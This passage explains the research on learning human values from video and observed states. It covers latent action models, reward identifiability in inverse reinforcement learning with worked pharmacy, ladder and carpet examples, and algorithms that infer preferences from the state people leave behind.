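In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent and a second, irrelevant agent eight dimensions of movement each. The code captured the first agent's actions first when the second agent's movements were half as strong. When they were twice as strong, it captured the second agent's movements first, and no code size excluded them. Random noise spread evenly over the picture did little harm at half the strength of the signal. Organised movement, which is very common in ordinary video, is a greater danger than such noise.

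A second result of theirs matters more for learning values. If the agent's action can be predicted from the current frame, the second network can learn to predict the action's effect without the code, so the code contains only the unpredictable part of the behaviour. In the simulations, the more predictable the policy was, the less information the code contained about the actions. For example, the model needs to represent stopping at a red light as an action only if the driver sometimes runs the light. Yet the habits people never break may be good evidence of what they care about. Video of many people acting differently in the same situation would help, because the frame alone would no longer be enough to predict the action.

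Nikulin and colleagues tested how distractions affect full neural networks. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated tasks, in which a cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid learn to move, and added 60 background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the agent's colour. With these distractions, LAPO did worse than a policy that simply copied the few labelled actions available.

A redesigned model produced codes from which a simple linear formula could read the true action eight times better. But final performance only roughly doubled, to slightly above that of plain copying. Part of the improvement came from enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, enough to hold the true action along with almost everything else in the scene. This does little for value learning, because a code that contains every change does not indicate which one somebody chose.

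*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), explains how the background gets into the code. The second network must reproduce the next frame, including its background, and it can get information about any new background only from the code. They prove for linear models that, when the background varies enough, the best solution to the training problem always puts some of it in the code.

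They also tested a full-scale model on pairs of videos in which two different-looking robots make the same movement. They computed the code from a first frame with robot A and a second frame with robot B, then had the model predict what follows the frame with robot A. If the code had contained only the action, the prediction would have shown robot A in its next position. Instead it looked like robot B, because the code had carried a picture of the future into the prediction. Compared with ordinary predictions, the match to A's true next frame fell by 7.3 decibels, or about five times the squared error, while the match to B's fell by only 1.9 decibels.

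### What labels and masks can fix

The simplest remedy is to use the action labels earlier in training. Nikulin and colleagues had labels for about 2.5% of their data, which researchers usually use only in the last step. When they also trained the code to predict these labels during the first stage, performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to a score of 0.44. The comparison is fair because every method had the same labels and differed only in how it used them. In Zhang's simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to keep out background movement that had previously dominated the code.

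The benefit has limits. When Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three kinds of body and used action labels from a fourth, the result was no better than copying the labelled actions and ignoring the video. This suggests that learning a robot's actions from video of people may work poorly, at least in busy scenes.

Lee and colleagues explain that action labels help because a label stays the same when the background changes, so a code that has to predict the label is pushed to ignore the background. Estimates of how each part of the image moves can sometimes do the same. Another remedy is to film the same event in two ways and use the code from one film to predict the next frame in the other. This favours changes that appear in both films, but the code would still capture a bus that passes in view of both cameras, regardless of who was driving it.

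In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) avoid labels during the first stage. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a standard image tool, then traces the agent's outline through the video. Training counts prediction errors only inside the outline, so describing the background no longer reduces the training error. They compared this method, MaskLAM, with LAPO and the label-guided model of Nikulin and colleagues on 14 simulated tasks. The table gives performance as a percentage of the expert's.

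| Method | Movement, plain scene | Movement, distractions | Manipulation, plain scene | Manipulation, distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24 | 8 | 85 | 64 |
| MaskLAM | 49 | 36 | 83 | 83 |
| Guided by 128,000 labels | 61 | 57 | 73 | 78 |

On the movement tasks, MaskLAM scores higher with distractions than LAPO does without them, but using labels still works clearly better. On the manipulation tasks, MaskLAM recovers nearly all of the performance that LAPO loses to distractions. It still needs some labels for its final step, though 2,000 were nearly enough for its best performance on the manipulation tasks.

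The box around the agent is a form of supervision, because a human has told the model which agent's behaviour to explain. It works in these tasks because the agent causes most of the movement inside the box. Fechner and colleagues point out that real video is different, and give the example of a commuter on an escalator, who moves upwards but chose only to step on. Someone whom a crowd pushes off a train also moves without having chosen to get off.

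### From wrong actions to wrong values

A few labels can do more than improve a robot's score. Suppose a researcher logs the remote control for several evenings and finds that the channel changes after 95% of presses, and in 5% of the minutes without one. If every household has the same kind of set, this fixes a and b for all of them. A viewer whose channel changes in 30% of the minutes must then press the button in

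(0.30 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 28%

of them, and the researcher never has to log that viewer's remote. This works only because a and b differ, so it would not help with the borrowed ladder.

Even for the television, we can calculate that the set itself caused about 12% of this viewer's channel changes, but we can't be sure which ones. A learner that treats every change as a choice may infer that the viewer likes the shopping channel from an evening when the set switched to it by itself, much as it may mistake a lucky result for a good choice. More video of the same kind won't correct this if the set tends to jump to the same channel, because the false evidence accumulates along with the true.

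The opposite mistake is to dismiss a choice as noise or miss it altogether. A parent may sit through a cartoon because a child is enjoying it, while another viewer sits through it because the remote is lost. A latent action model has almost nothing to encode in either case, since the viewer barely moves. The same is true of a passer-by who sees an open handbag and leaves it alone. Action labels would help here only if they included "leaves it alone" as an action. The labels in these experiments record the movements of simulated bodies, so they teach a model to detect movement, but a person may show restraint without moving.

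## Which rewards the observed states cannot tell apart

Even with an unlimited record of actions and the exact transition function, neither of which video provides, a learner could not settle on one reward function. What the learner loses by not seeing actions is therefore measured by the further uncertainty that their absence adds.

### What stays open when every action is known

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure the uncertainty for the kind of choice model used earlier for the commuter. A person in this model maximises total reward plus an entropy weight λ times the entropy of their policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is high when they spread their choices evenly. With this bonus, the person takes better actions more often but doesn't rule out the others. Economists reach the same formulas without assuming that people like variety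 for its own sake. As Rawat and Rust explain, they attribute the apparent randomness to reasons that the person can see and the observer cannot.

If λ were zero, the person would always take the best action, and the log would show little more than which action that was. A reward function that scored everything the same would fit any behaviour, because every action would be equally good.

With λ above zero, Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes every reward function that fits. Take any policy π that gives each action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes π the best policy and makes v(s) the total that the person can expect from s onwards, including the entropy bonus:

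R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

The first term is higher for actions the person chooses more often. The middle term, v(s), is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect how those actions compare. The last term subtracts the discounted value of where the action leads, because people may choose an action for its consequences rather than for itself.

A complete log determines π and T, but not v. Setting v to zero everywhere gives R = λ log π(a|s). With λ at 1, the commuter's reward would be about −0.31 for the river road and −1.31 for the motorway, and the commuter would care about nothing that happens after the choice. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator", which fits the observed behaviour perfectly but is generally not the true reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods rely on a similar tacit assumption,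 that the person is short-sighted.

With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk numbers, but the policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state because its probabilities add up to one. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free dimensions in the reward, one for each state, which correspond to the n values of v. One of these dimensions is harmless, since adding the same constant to every score changes no decision.

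Replacing one v with another changes the reward by what Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999 called potential shaping. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replaces R(s,a) with

R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 on one bridge and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 0.9. A driver gains 9 points on the step that leads onto the bridge and loses 10 on the step that leads off it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. No route becomes better or worse, so we can't tell from a record of the driver's routes whether the bridge points are part of what the driver wants.

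*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. If the transition function and discount are fixed, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and adds that rewards can take any value in states the person never reaches.

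### What deleting the actions adds

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to compare kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function from the true reward function to the data the source would produce in unlimited quantity. If two reward functions produce the same data, no one can distinguish them using that source. The paper shows that they also remain indistinguishable in anything computed from that data.

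A record of states is a full log with the actions deleted. If two reward functions produce the same log, they also produce the same states, so no algorithm can make the state record less ambiguous than the log. The two can be equally ambiguous, as in chess, where each change of position reveals the move.

Theorem 1 also allows an exact count of the extra loss, provided that the learner knows the transition function, which video alone does not supply. The argument takes four steps:

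1. In state s, the record shows how often each next state follows. This is the mixture P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).
2. Write out the next-state probabilities of each action as a row of numbers, which gives k rows. Suppose that only r of them are linearly independent, so that weighted sums of those r rows produce all the others.
3. There are then k − r independent ways to shift probability between the actions without changing P(s'|s). The shifts keep the total probability at one, because every row adds up to one. They are possible in both directions, because in this model the person takes every action at least occasionally.
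4. By Theorem 1, each of the resulting policies, combined with any v, gives a reward function. No two combinations give the same one, since a reward function determines both its best policy and its values.

So the state record leaves k − r dimensions open in each state, in addition to the n that were already open. When r = k in every state, the missing actions add no ambiguity. When all actions within each state have the same effect, r is 1 and the total is n + n(k − 1) = nk. This leaves every number in the reward function free, so the record contains no information about it.

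The condition r = k does not require each change to reveal the action behind it. Suppose the neighbour with the ladder refuses half of all requests, and each day the borrower either asks for the ladder or takes it without asking. If the ladder moves on 55% of days, the borrower must be asking on 90% of all days (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55). Nobody can tell exactly which days those were, but Theorem 1 needs only the percentages.

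A third option is to leave the ladder where it is. Asking moves the ladder half the time, taking always moves it, and leaving it alone never does. All three effects are different, but asking has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose between the other two, so r is 2 and k is 3. If the ladder moves on half of all days, the borrower may be asking every day, or may never ask and take it every other day. The open dimension can still have limits. If the ladder moves on 90% of days, the borrower cannot be asking on more than 20% of them, because half of all requests are refused and the ladder stays put on only 10% of days.

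Economists often remove the original n dimensions of ambiguity by assumption. They pick one "anchor action" in each state and treat its reward as known, which supplies the n missing numbers. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions even when the model fits perfectly. Anchors are further limited when the learner doesn't see actions, because they fix v once the policy is known, but the k − r dimensions come from not knowing the policy.

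### Paying and taking

In the pharmacy, suppose that 98% of customers pay and 2% take the medicine without paying. Both options lead to the same view of a customer at the door. Set λ to 1, and subtract Theorem 1's formula for taking from its formula for paying. The v(s) terms cancel because both actions start in the same state, and the γ terms cancel because both lead to the same next state. That leaves

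R(s,pay) − R(s,take) = log 0.98 − log 0.02 = ln 49 ≈ 3.89

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) obtains the same log-odds formula in its own two-action example. A full log determines this gap exactly, despite the n free dimensions, because any potential shifts the rewards of two actions with the same consequences by the same amount. The gap is proportional to the entropy weight λ, so setting λ to 2 would double it to 7.78.

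Without the actions, k is 2 and r is 1. Any share p of paying customers is consistent with the film, so the gap, log(p/(1 − p)), can be any number. It is 3.89 if 98% pay, zero if half pay, and −3.89 if 98% steal.

This ambiguity is more serious than shaping. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity does harm only when it changes the answer to the question at hand. Shaping never changes which policy is best in the environment where the learner watched people, so a robot that works in the same shop can tolerate it. But some reward functions that fit the film make paying the best policy and others make stealing the best, so the robot can go wrong even in that shop.

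A learner might avoid the problem by using a reward that depends only on states. Such a reward scores both actions equally, so the gap is zero and the model predicts that people pay only half the time. Even this figure depends on how the designer lists the options. If the model distinguishes three ways of taking the medicine without paying, all four actions are equally likely and the predicted share who pay falls to 25%.

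The film becomes more useful if stealing has some visible effect. Suppose the shop has an alarm that goes off for one thief in ten and never for a paying customer. The film shows the alarm going off in 0.2% of visits. A learner who knows these rates can divide 0.2% by 0.1 and conclude that 2% of visits involve theft.

The states now reveal the policy, but the consequences of paying and taking are no longer the same, so they no longer cancel. Write c for the discounted cost to a customer of being stopped. Theorem 1 then gives

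R(s,pay) − R(s,take) = 3.89 − 0.1c

If c is zero, customers dislike stealing itself, by 3.89. If c is 38.9, they don't mind stealing and fear only the alarm. These two reward functions differ by a potential, so even a complete log of this shop could not show whether customers are honest or afraid. The alarm makes the film as informative as the log. Without it, the log would show how much customers mind stealing, but the film would show nothing about it.

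The difference matters when circumstances change. If the alarm breaks and everyone knows it, the honest customers still pay 98% of the time, while the frightened ones pay half the time.

### The case for rewards on states alone

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) address this kind of failure in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a reward function learned in one environment to produce the right behaviour in another with a different transition function, so they made the learned reward depend only on the state.

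Their main theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. If the learner finds a state-only reward that explains the observed policy, and the transition function meets a certain condition, then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. It therefore leads to the right policy under any other transition function as well. This holds because adding a potential Φ usually makes the reward depend on the action, through the state that the action leads to. The reward stays state-only only if Φ has the same expected value after every action available in a state. If that forces Φ to be constant, shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

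Fu and colleagues call their condition decomposability. It requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step.

Cao and colleagues show that the condition is too weak on some readings, because it leaves the role of actions unclear. For example, a passenger on a bus that wanders at random over the whole city has nothing to decide, so we can't learn from the trip which stops the passenger likes, even if every stop is linked to every other. The exact requirement is that only a constant Φ has, in every state, the same expected value after every action.

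They prove that linked states are both necessary and sufficient in two common cases, provided linking requires a choice of action. In the first, each action has a single result. In the second, every state offers as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. This second condition requires enough different actions to separate the next states. It differs from r = k, which requires enough different effects to separate the actions, so that the policy can be recovered from film.

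Linking can fail in ordinary life, for example when someone must spend every night at home and every day somewhere else. They can choose only where to go in the daytime. Adding 1 to the reward of every home state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every daytime state doesn't change any of their choices. Their behaviour may therefore show that they prefer the library to the gym, but not how much they like being at home compared with going out.

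Restricting the reward to states works well in Fu and colleagues' experiments. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, their method recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state. A reward that could also depend on actions fitted the original environment, but did little better than random behaviour after the transition function changed. In a maze, the learner watched an expert go round the left side of a wall, then had to reach the goal after the gap had moved to the right. Only their algorithm with a state-only reward did so consistently. The rewards that included actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

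They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl forward on its hind legs, and scored 130. It scored 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 with a policy copied from the intact robot.

The restriction to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On another simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions.

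These results support a state-only reward when people care about where they end up, as in the maze. They don't support learning from film, because Fu and colleagues' algorithm is given the expert's actions and only the reward function leaves them out.

According to a second, converse theorem in the same paper, a reward that leads to the right policy under every transition function must depend on the state alone. But the proofs again assume that the true reward depends only on the state. If customers dislike stealing as such, the true reward depends on the action, and it carries over to every environment because it is true. A learner limited to state-only rewards would model the honest customers in the shop with the alarm as frightened ones, and would predict that they pay only half the time once the alarm breaks. A designer could avoid this by adding "has paid" to the state, which makes the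 act part of the outcome.

Skalse and colleagues give a better reason to limit what a reward can depend on. If the reward can depend on the next state as well as the present state and action, as in some models, behaviour reveals at most the average reward over the states an action may lead to. If the probabilities of those states change in a new environment, the learned average for that action can take any value. Restricting the reward to states avoids this failure, but so does restricting it to states and actions, which still lets the reward differ between paying and taking.

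### Why film cannot test the assumption

Whether a state-only reward fits a person is a factual question, and Cao and colleagues provide a test for it. Choose a reference action a₀. A state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some function v satisfies, for every state and action,

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)) v(s')

The left side measures how much the person prefers action a to the reference action. The right side is the difference in value between where the two actions lead. The equation requires every preference between actions to come entirely from their consequences. There are n(k − 1) such equations and n unknown values, so with more than two actions, most policies will not satisfy all the equations.

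With stealing as the reference action in the pharmacy without an alarm, the left side for paying is 3.89 and the right side is zero for any v, so a state-only reward cannot explain the customers' behaviour. But the left side depends on π, which the film does not show. A learner with only the film can assume that half the customers pay. Both sides are then zero, and a state-only reward satisfies the equation.

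Film can rule out a state-only reward only if every policy consistent with the film fails the test. This can happen when r = k, because only one policy is then consistent with the film. Otherwise, a state-only reward may fit the film well only because the learner filled in the missing actions to match the assumption. For example, a state-only reward fits the pharmacy film perfectly, even though no such reward can explain how 98% of the customers behave.

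In the shop with the alarm, the film does reveal the policy, but a state-only reward with c at 38.9 still fits it, however much the customers dislike stealing, because one shop with one alarm gives only one equation in two unknowns.

### What a second environment or discount rate recovers

Suppose the shop installs a better alarm that stops one thief in five, and the customers know it. The camera now sees the alarm go off in 0.075% of visits, so about 0.375% of customers steal, and the odds of paying are about 266 to 1. Write g for how much the customers dislike the act itself. Assume that g and c stay the same, and that the customers follow the choice model. The two alarms then give

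g + 0.1c = ln 49 ≈ 3.89

g + 0.2c = ln 266 ≈ 5.58

The solution is c ≈ 16.9 and g ≈ 2.2, so these customers dislike both stealing and being stopped. A state-only reward would set g to zero and c to 38.9, which would give odds of about 2,400 to 1 with the better alarm. The film therefore rules out a state-only reward, even though nobody recorded any payments.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for learners who know the policy in each environment. If people have the same reward function in two environments whose transition functions differ enough, only one reward function can explain both policies, up to a constant. Theorem 1 allows a free choice of v in each environment, but the two choices must now lead to the same R, which gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. The transition functions differ enough if these equations leave only constants free. This condition may fail when actions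 have very similar effects in both environments.

Observing people with two different discount rates can also help distinguish between possible rewards. Each choice depends on an immediate reward and the value of what comes later, and people with different discount rates weigh the two differently. If a fine for stealing arrives by post, it will have less effect on customers who hardly care about next week, while their dislike of stealing will affect them just as much.

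To demonstrate this, Cao and colleagues created a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the learner the exact transition function and the exact policy of an agent with a discount rate of 0.95. From six random starting points, the learner found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true one. When it also had the agent's policy for a discount rate of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large and came from the optimization.

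A known end date can also help, if the reward for each action stays the same over time. On the last step, the choice affects what comes afterwards only through a final reward, which the learner must know. On earlier steps, later rewards matter more to the choice. Cao and colleagues prove that how a policy changes as the end approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, if people can reach every state and their actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

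All these methods assume that the reward stays the same, which is harder to ensure with people than in a simulation. Shoppers in two towns may differ in honesty as well as in the alarms they face, and patient people may have different values from impatient ones. Small errors can also lead to much larger errors in the estimated reward. If the new alarm stopped 11% of thieves instead of 20%, the difference between the two equations would be only 0.01c, and an error of 0.1 in either logarithm would change the estimate of c by 10.

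Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits the old environment. The learner can make these predictions without knowing which reward function is right.

For the film, however, a second environment helps only if paying and taking affect the state differently there. If they have the same effect in every environment, swapping their scores does not change the film. The value of being in the shop depends on the two scores only through the sum exp(R(s,pay)/λ) + exp(R(s,take)/λ), which is the same after the swap, so everything else the customers do stays the same too. A town where 98% of people pay and a town where 98% steal would therefore produce the same film in all these environments and at every discount rate.

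## Inferring preferences from the state people leave behind

A single photograph of the pharmacy contains even less information than the film, but one state of the world can still be good evidence about values because people have often spent a long time shaping it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a household robot starts work in a room people have already shaped. If an unbroken vase stands where people often walk, they have probably taken care not to knock it over. If there is a basket of apples near an apple tree, somebody picked them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of shoes that somebody has lined up at an entrance.

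The state people leave behind is most useful as evidence of wishes that nobody thinks to mention. People who send a robot to the next room rarely add that it should not break anything on the way. A rule against changing anything would prevent breakage, but would also stop the robot from making changes that people want. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that a final state is particularly good evidence of what should stay as it is.

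### An untouched carpet

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) applies this reasoning to a clean floor. If the people who use the room wanted the floor dirty, they would have made it dirty, and if they didn't care, they would have walked over it in dirty shoes at some point. So they probably want it clean.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose a pale carpet lies in the middle of a room, every step on it leaves a lasting mark, and someone has crossed the room ten times. If they are indifferent and walk over the carpet half the time, the probability that it stays clean is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If they avoid it 95% of the time, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A clean carpet is therefore about 600 times as likely if they avoid it as if they are indifferent. An observer who initially gave avoidance a probability of 1% and indifference 99% should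 give avoidance about 86% after seeing the clean carpet.

In this case the observer loses nothing by not seeing the actions. Only ten detours could have left the carpet clean, so an observer with a full log would count ten detours and calculate the same two probabilities.

If nobody crossed the room, however, the carpet stays clean whatever people want. Both probabilities are then 1, and the clean carpet is no evidence at all. Even a small doubt on this point does a lot of damage. If there is one chance in ten that nobody crossed, the ratio becomes

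(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.60) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 6

instead of 600. If the chance is one in two, the ratio is only 1.6. Here a log would help, because it would show whether anyone crossed.

A log would also help if someone might have cleaned the carpet. A person who walks over it and vacuums afterwards leaves the same state as a person who walks round it. Both seem to want a clean carpet, but perhaps only the second minds people walking on it.

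### Adding up the possible pasts

Shah and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It observes one state, s₀, and tries to infer the reward function of a person called Alice, who has been acting there:

1. The designers list features of a state, such as the number of broken vases or of apples in the basket. A candidate reward function gives each feature a weight, and θ stands for the whole list of weights.
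2. The algorithm assumes that Alice has acted for N steps. It works out how she would behave if θ described her wishes, using the same kind of choice model as for the commuter.
3. For every past that ends in s₀, it multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, of each action and of each result. It then adds up these products.
4. It adjusts θ to make the total larger, while a prior makes extreme weights improbable.
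5. It adds the inferred reward to the reward that the designers specified for the robot's task, and the robot plans with the sum.

The total in step 3 is

P(s₀|θ) = Σ P(s₋N) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ,θ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ),

where the sum runs over all sequences of states and actions that end in s₀. The algorithm does not have to list them one by one, because it can pool all the pasts that reach the same state at the same time.

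Without a prior, the inferred dislike of stepping on the carpet could grow without limit, because a clean carpet is even more likely if the person always avoids it than if they avoid it 95% of the time.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds. The specified reward left out something Alice cared about in every test except an easier version of the battery test. The table gives the results when the algorithm knew where Alice had started.

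| Test | What the robot observes | What the algorithm infers | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | The vase near Alice's route is intact | Alice dislikes broken vases and slightly likes carpets | Walks round the vase |
| Toy train | The train and the vase are intact | She dislikes broken trains and vases, and doesn't mind where the train is | Avoids both |
| Apples | Two apples are in a basket that was empty at the start | She likes apples in baskets, dislikes them on trees and slightly likes carrying them | Harvests apples, though its specified reward is zero |
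| Batteries | One of two batteries is gone and the train is running | She wants the train to run and dislikes batteries | Puts the other battery in the train |
| Distant vase | A vase far from Alice's route is intact | Almost nothing about vases | Breaks the vase |

A simpler robot that avoided any difference from the observed state immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. The algorithm instead used a model of how the train moves to infer that Alice had not chosen the train's position.

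Some of the inferred preferences are wrong. Alice's routes usually crossed carpets, so the algorithm inferred that she liked carpets. In the battery test, she used a battery to run the train, but the algorithm could hardly distinguish this from a wish to have fewer batteries. The mistake did no harm in the test, where using the last battery was correct, but a robot that made it in a house with a drawer full of batteries might throw them away.

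The distant vase is like the carpet that nobody crossed. Alice had no reason to go near it, so its survival is weak evidence of her wishes. When the algorithm was not given her starting position, the robot avoided this vase too, because the inference now included pasts in which her shortest route went over it. Shah and colleagues count this as an improvement, and the robot did behave better. But the added evidence that Alice cared about the vase came from journeys she never made. Even if she cared nothing for it, she would have left it intact, and the algorithm would still have inferred that she cared.

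### Working backwards with learned models

Summing over every possible past is feasible in a small grid world, but not for a body with many joints. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples pasts instead. One network estimates which action the person took just before the observed state, and another estimates the state in which they took it. Repeating this produces a possible past. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using the behaviour that its current reward estimate would produce. It raises the weight of features that are more common in the backward simulation and lowers the weight of those more common in the forward one.

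Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. Every backward simulation starts from an intact vase, but the forward simulations break it, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases.

Lindner and colleagues also replace the hand-written features with ones that a network learns from experience in the environment. They keep the reward to a weighted sum of these features because a network that could score states freely might give 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other. They still need to know the dynamics, since they use a simulator to train the two backward models and correct those models' errors.

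They took single states from simulated robots that were already good at a task and compared the full algorithm with a shortcut that only rewards similarity to the observed state. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Task | Skilled robot | Full algorithm | Resemblance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
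| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopping | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The shortcut scored higher on three of the four tasks, although the forward-running scores varied widely between runs. The states include joint speeds, so a single state already shows that the cheetah is running and in which direction. These tasks are therefore weak evidence that reconstructing the past helps.

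Better evidence comes from a simulated cheetah that balances on its front leg. Given one state, the full algorithm trained the cheetah to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell, while the shortcut produced nothing like the original skill. Jumping was harder to learn. The cheetah hopped erratically when the algorithm was given one state and came close to the original jump only when it was given 50 states, perhaps because many different jumps pass through the same position in the air.

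### Crumbs on the floor

People also reconstruct past actions from what they find. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), participants saw plans of rooms drawn as seven-by-seven grids. Each room had up to three doors, possible goals in three corners and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which door someone had used and which corner that person was heading for.

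The researchers compared these judgements with a model that works much like Shah's algorithm:

P(scene | door, goal) = Σ P(scene | path) P(path | door, goal)

The model assumes that people take efficient paths and are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along them. A path of four squares leaves crumbs on any given square along it with probability 1/4, and a path of eight with probability 1/8, so finding crumbs on a square is evidence that the person took a shorter path through it.

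In the first experiment, 40 people judged 23 rooms. Their average answers correlated at 0.94 with the model's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A rival model that used only the number of doors and the distances between crumbs, doors and goals reached 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to participants' answers. In a follow-up with 160 people, the plans also showed which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. The correlation was 0.91, so people combined the crumbs with what they knew of the person's habits.

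Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings correlated with the first group's answers at 0.89, which supports the idea that people answer such questions by imagining what happened. In a final experiment, 40 people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The correlation with the model fell to 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.91.

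*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to harder scenes, using 200 participants. In one task, a fire alarm has interrupted someone spelling a word with letter blocks. Participants judged which word the person was spelling and which blocks they had touched. The model's answers again correlated strongly with people's.

Chandra and colleagues' main advance was efficiency. The earlier model simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the observed state, which took more than 300,000 samples per goal. Chandra and colleagues instead trace paths backwards from the observed state, favouring steps that the person would probably have taken, and then correct for the bias this selection introduces. Ten samples per goal gave results of similar quality.

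These correlations measure agreement between people and a model rather than accuracy, because nobody had walked through the rooms. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also told participants that someone had been there and had gone directly to one of the three goals. An observer in a real house would have to check those assumptions.

### Did somebody bring this about?

The first assumption is that a person caused what the observer sees. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review how people read physical traces and describe evidence that even infants associate order with someone's actions. This association can disappear or reverse when a natural force such as gravity explains the order equally well. But people also see agents where there are none, and a machine that treats order as a sign of care could make the same mistake with a neat row of icicles.

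People can also value things that nobody brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people need but did not put there. Their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a possibly important one for more capable systems.

Many actions, like the borrower's request for the ladder, leave no physical trace. *Social inferences from physical evidence* describes research with children on the traces left when someone lifts an upside-down cup and puts it back. If the cup holds rice, some grains will probably spill, but if it holds a few large stones, there may be no sign that anyone touched it.

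### How the world works, and for how long

An observer must also know what would have happened without anyone's effort. A vase gathers dust if people leave it alone. A robot that doesn't know this may conclude that its owner put the dust there on purpose.

The time span matters for a similar reason. If the person crossed the room three times instead of ten, the clean carpet would be only about seven times as likely under avoidance as under indifference. An observer who wrongly assumed ten crossings would still be right to favor avoidance, but would be far too confident.

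Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave their algorithm the wrong time span. If the span was too short, the algorithm learned little, because one or two actions can serve many goals. If the span was too long, it still learned what to leave alone but became worse at learning tasks. For instance, if it assumed that someone had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that they didn't care much about apples. In the worst cases, the robot did about as well as with the specified reward alone.

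The algorithm also assumes that Alice has finished what she was doing. A robot that arrives while scaffolding surrounds a house could therefore wrongly infer that the owners want it there permanently. Chandra and colleagues drop both this assumption and the fixed time span. They allow pasts of any length and treat the snapshot as equally likely to come from any point on the person's path to a goal. Their model must still be given a description of how the world works and a list of possible goals, so it would infer that the scaffolding is temporary only if the list included "repair the roof".

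### Neglect, poverty and power

Even an observer who knows exactly what happened may misread what people wanted. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An empty refrigerator may belong to someone who prefers to eat out or to someone who has run out of money.

Jeon and colleagues describe the state of the world as a choice that people make from a set of possible states. They warn that relying on this set is risky because the observer doesn't see it and may get it wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 tenants in a building have white walls and 10 have painted theirs. If all of them were free to paint, the choice model used earlier for the commuter would put the preference for white at log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. But if 80 of the leases forbid painting, then 10 of the 20 tenants who had a choice painted their walls, and the estimated preference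 is zero.

To correct this mistake, the observer needs to see the leases, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing what options people had. A complete log of the tenants' actions would not be enough, since it would show only that 90 of them never painted.

The state of the carpet may also reflect another person's power. If an employer has forbidden a cleaner to walk on it, it stays clean because the employer wants it clean and the cleaner wants to keep the job. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes one person shaped the state, when in reality many people do, each limited by the others. They expect such settings to require new algorithms.

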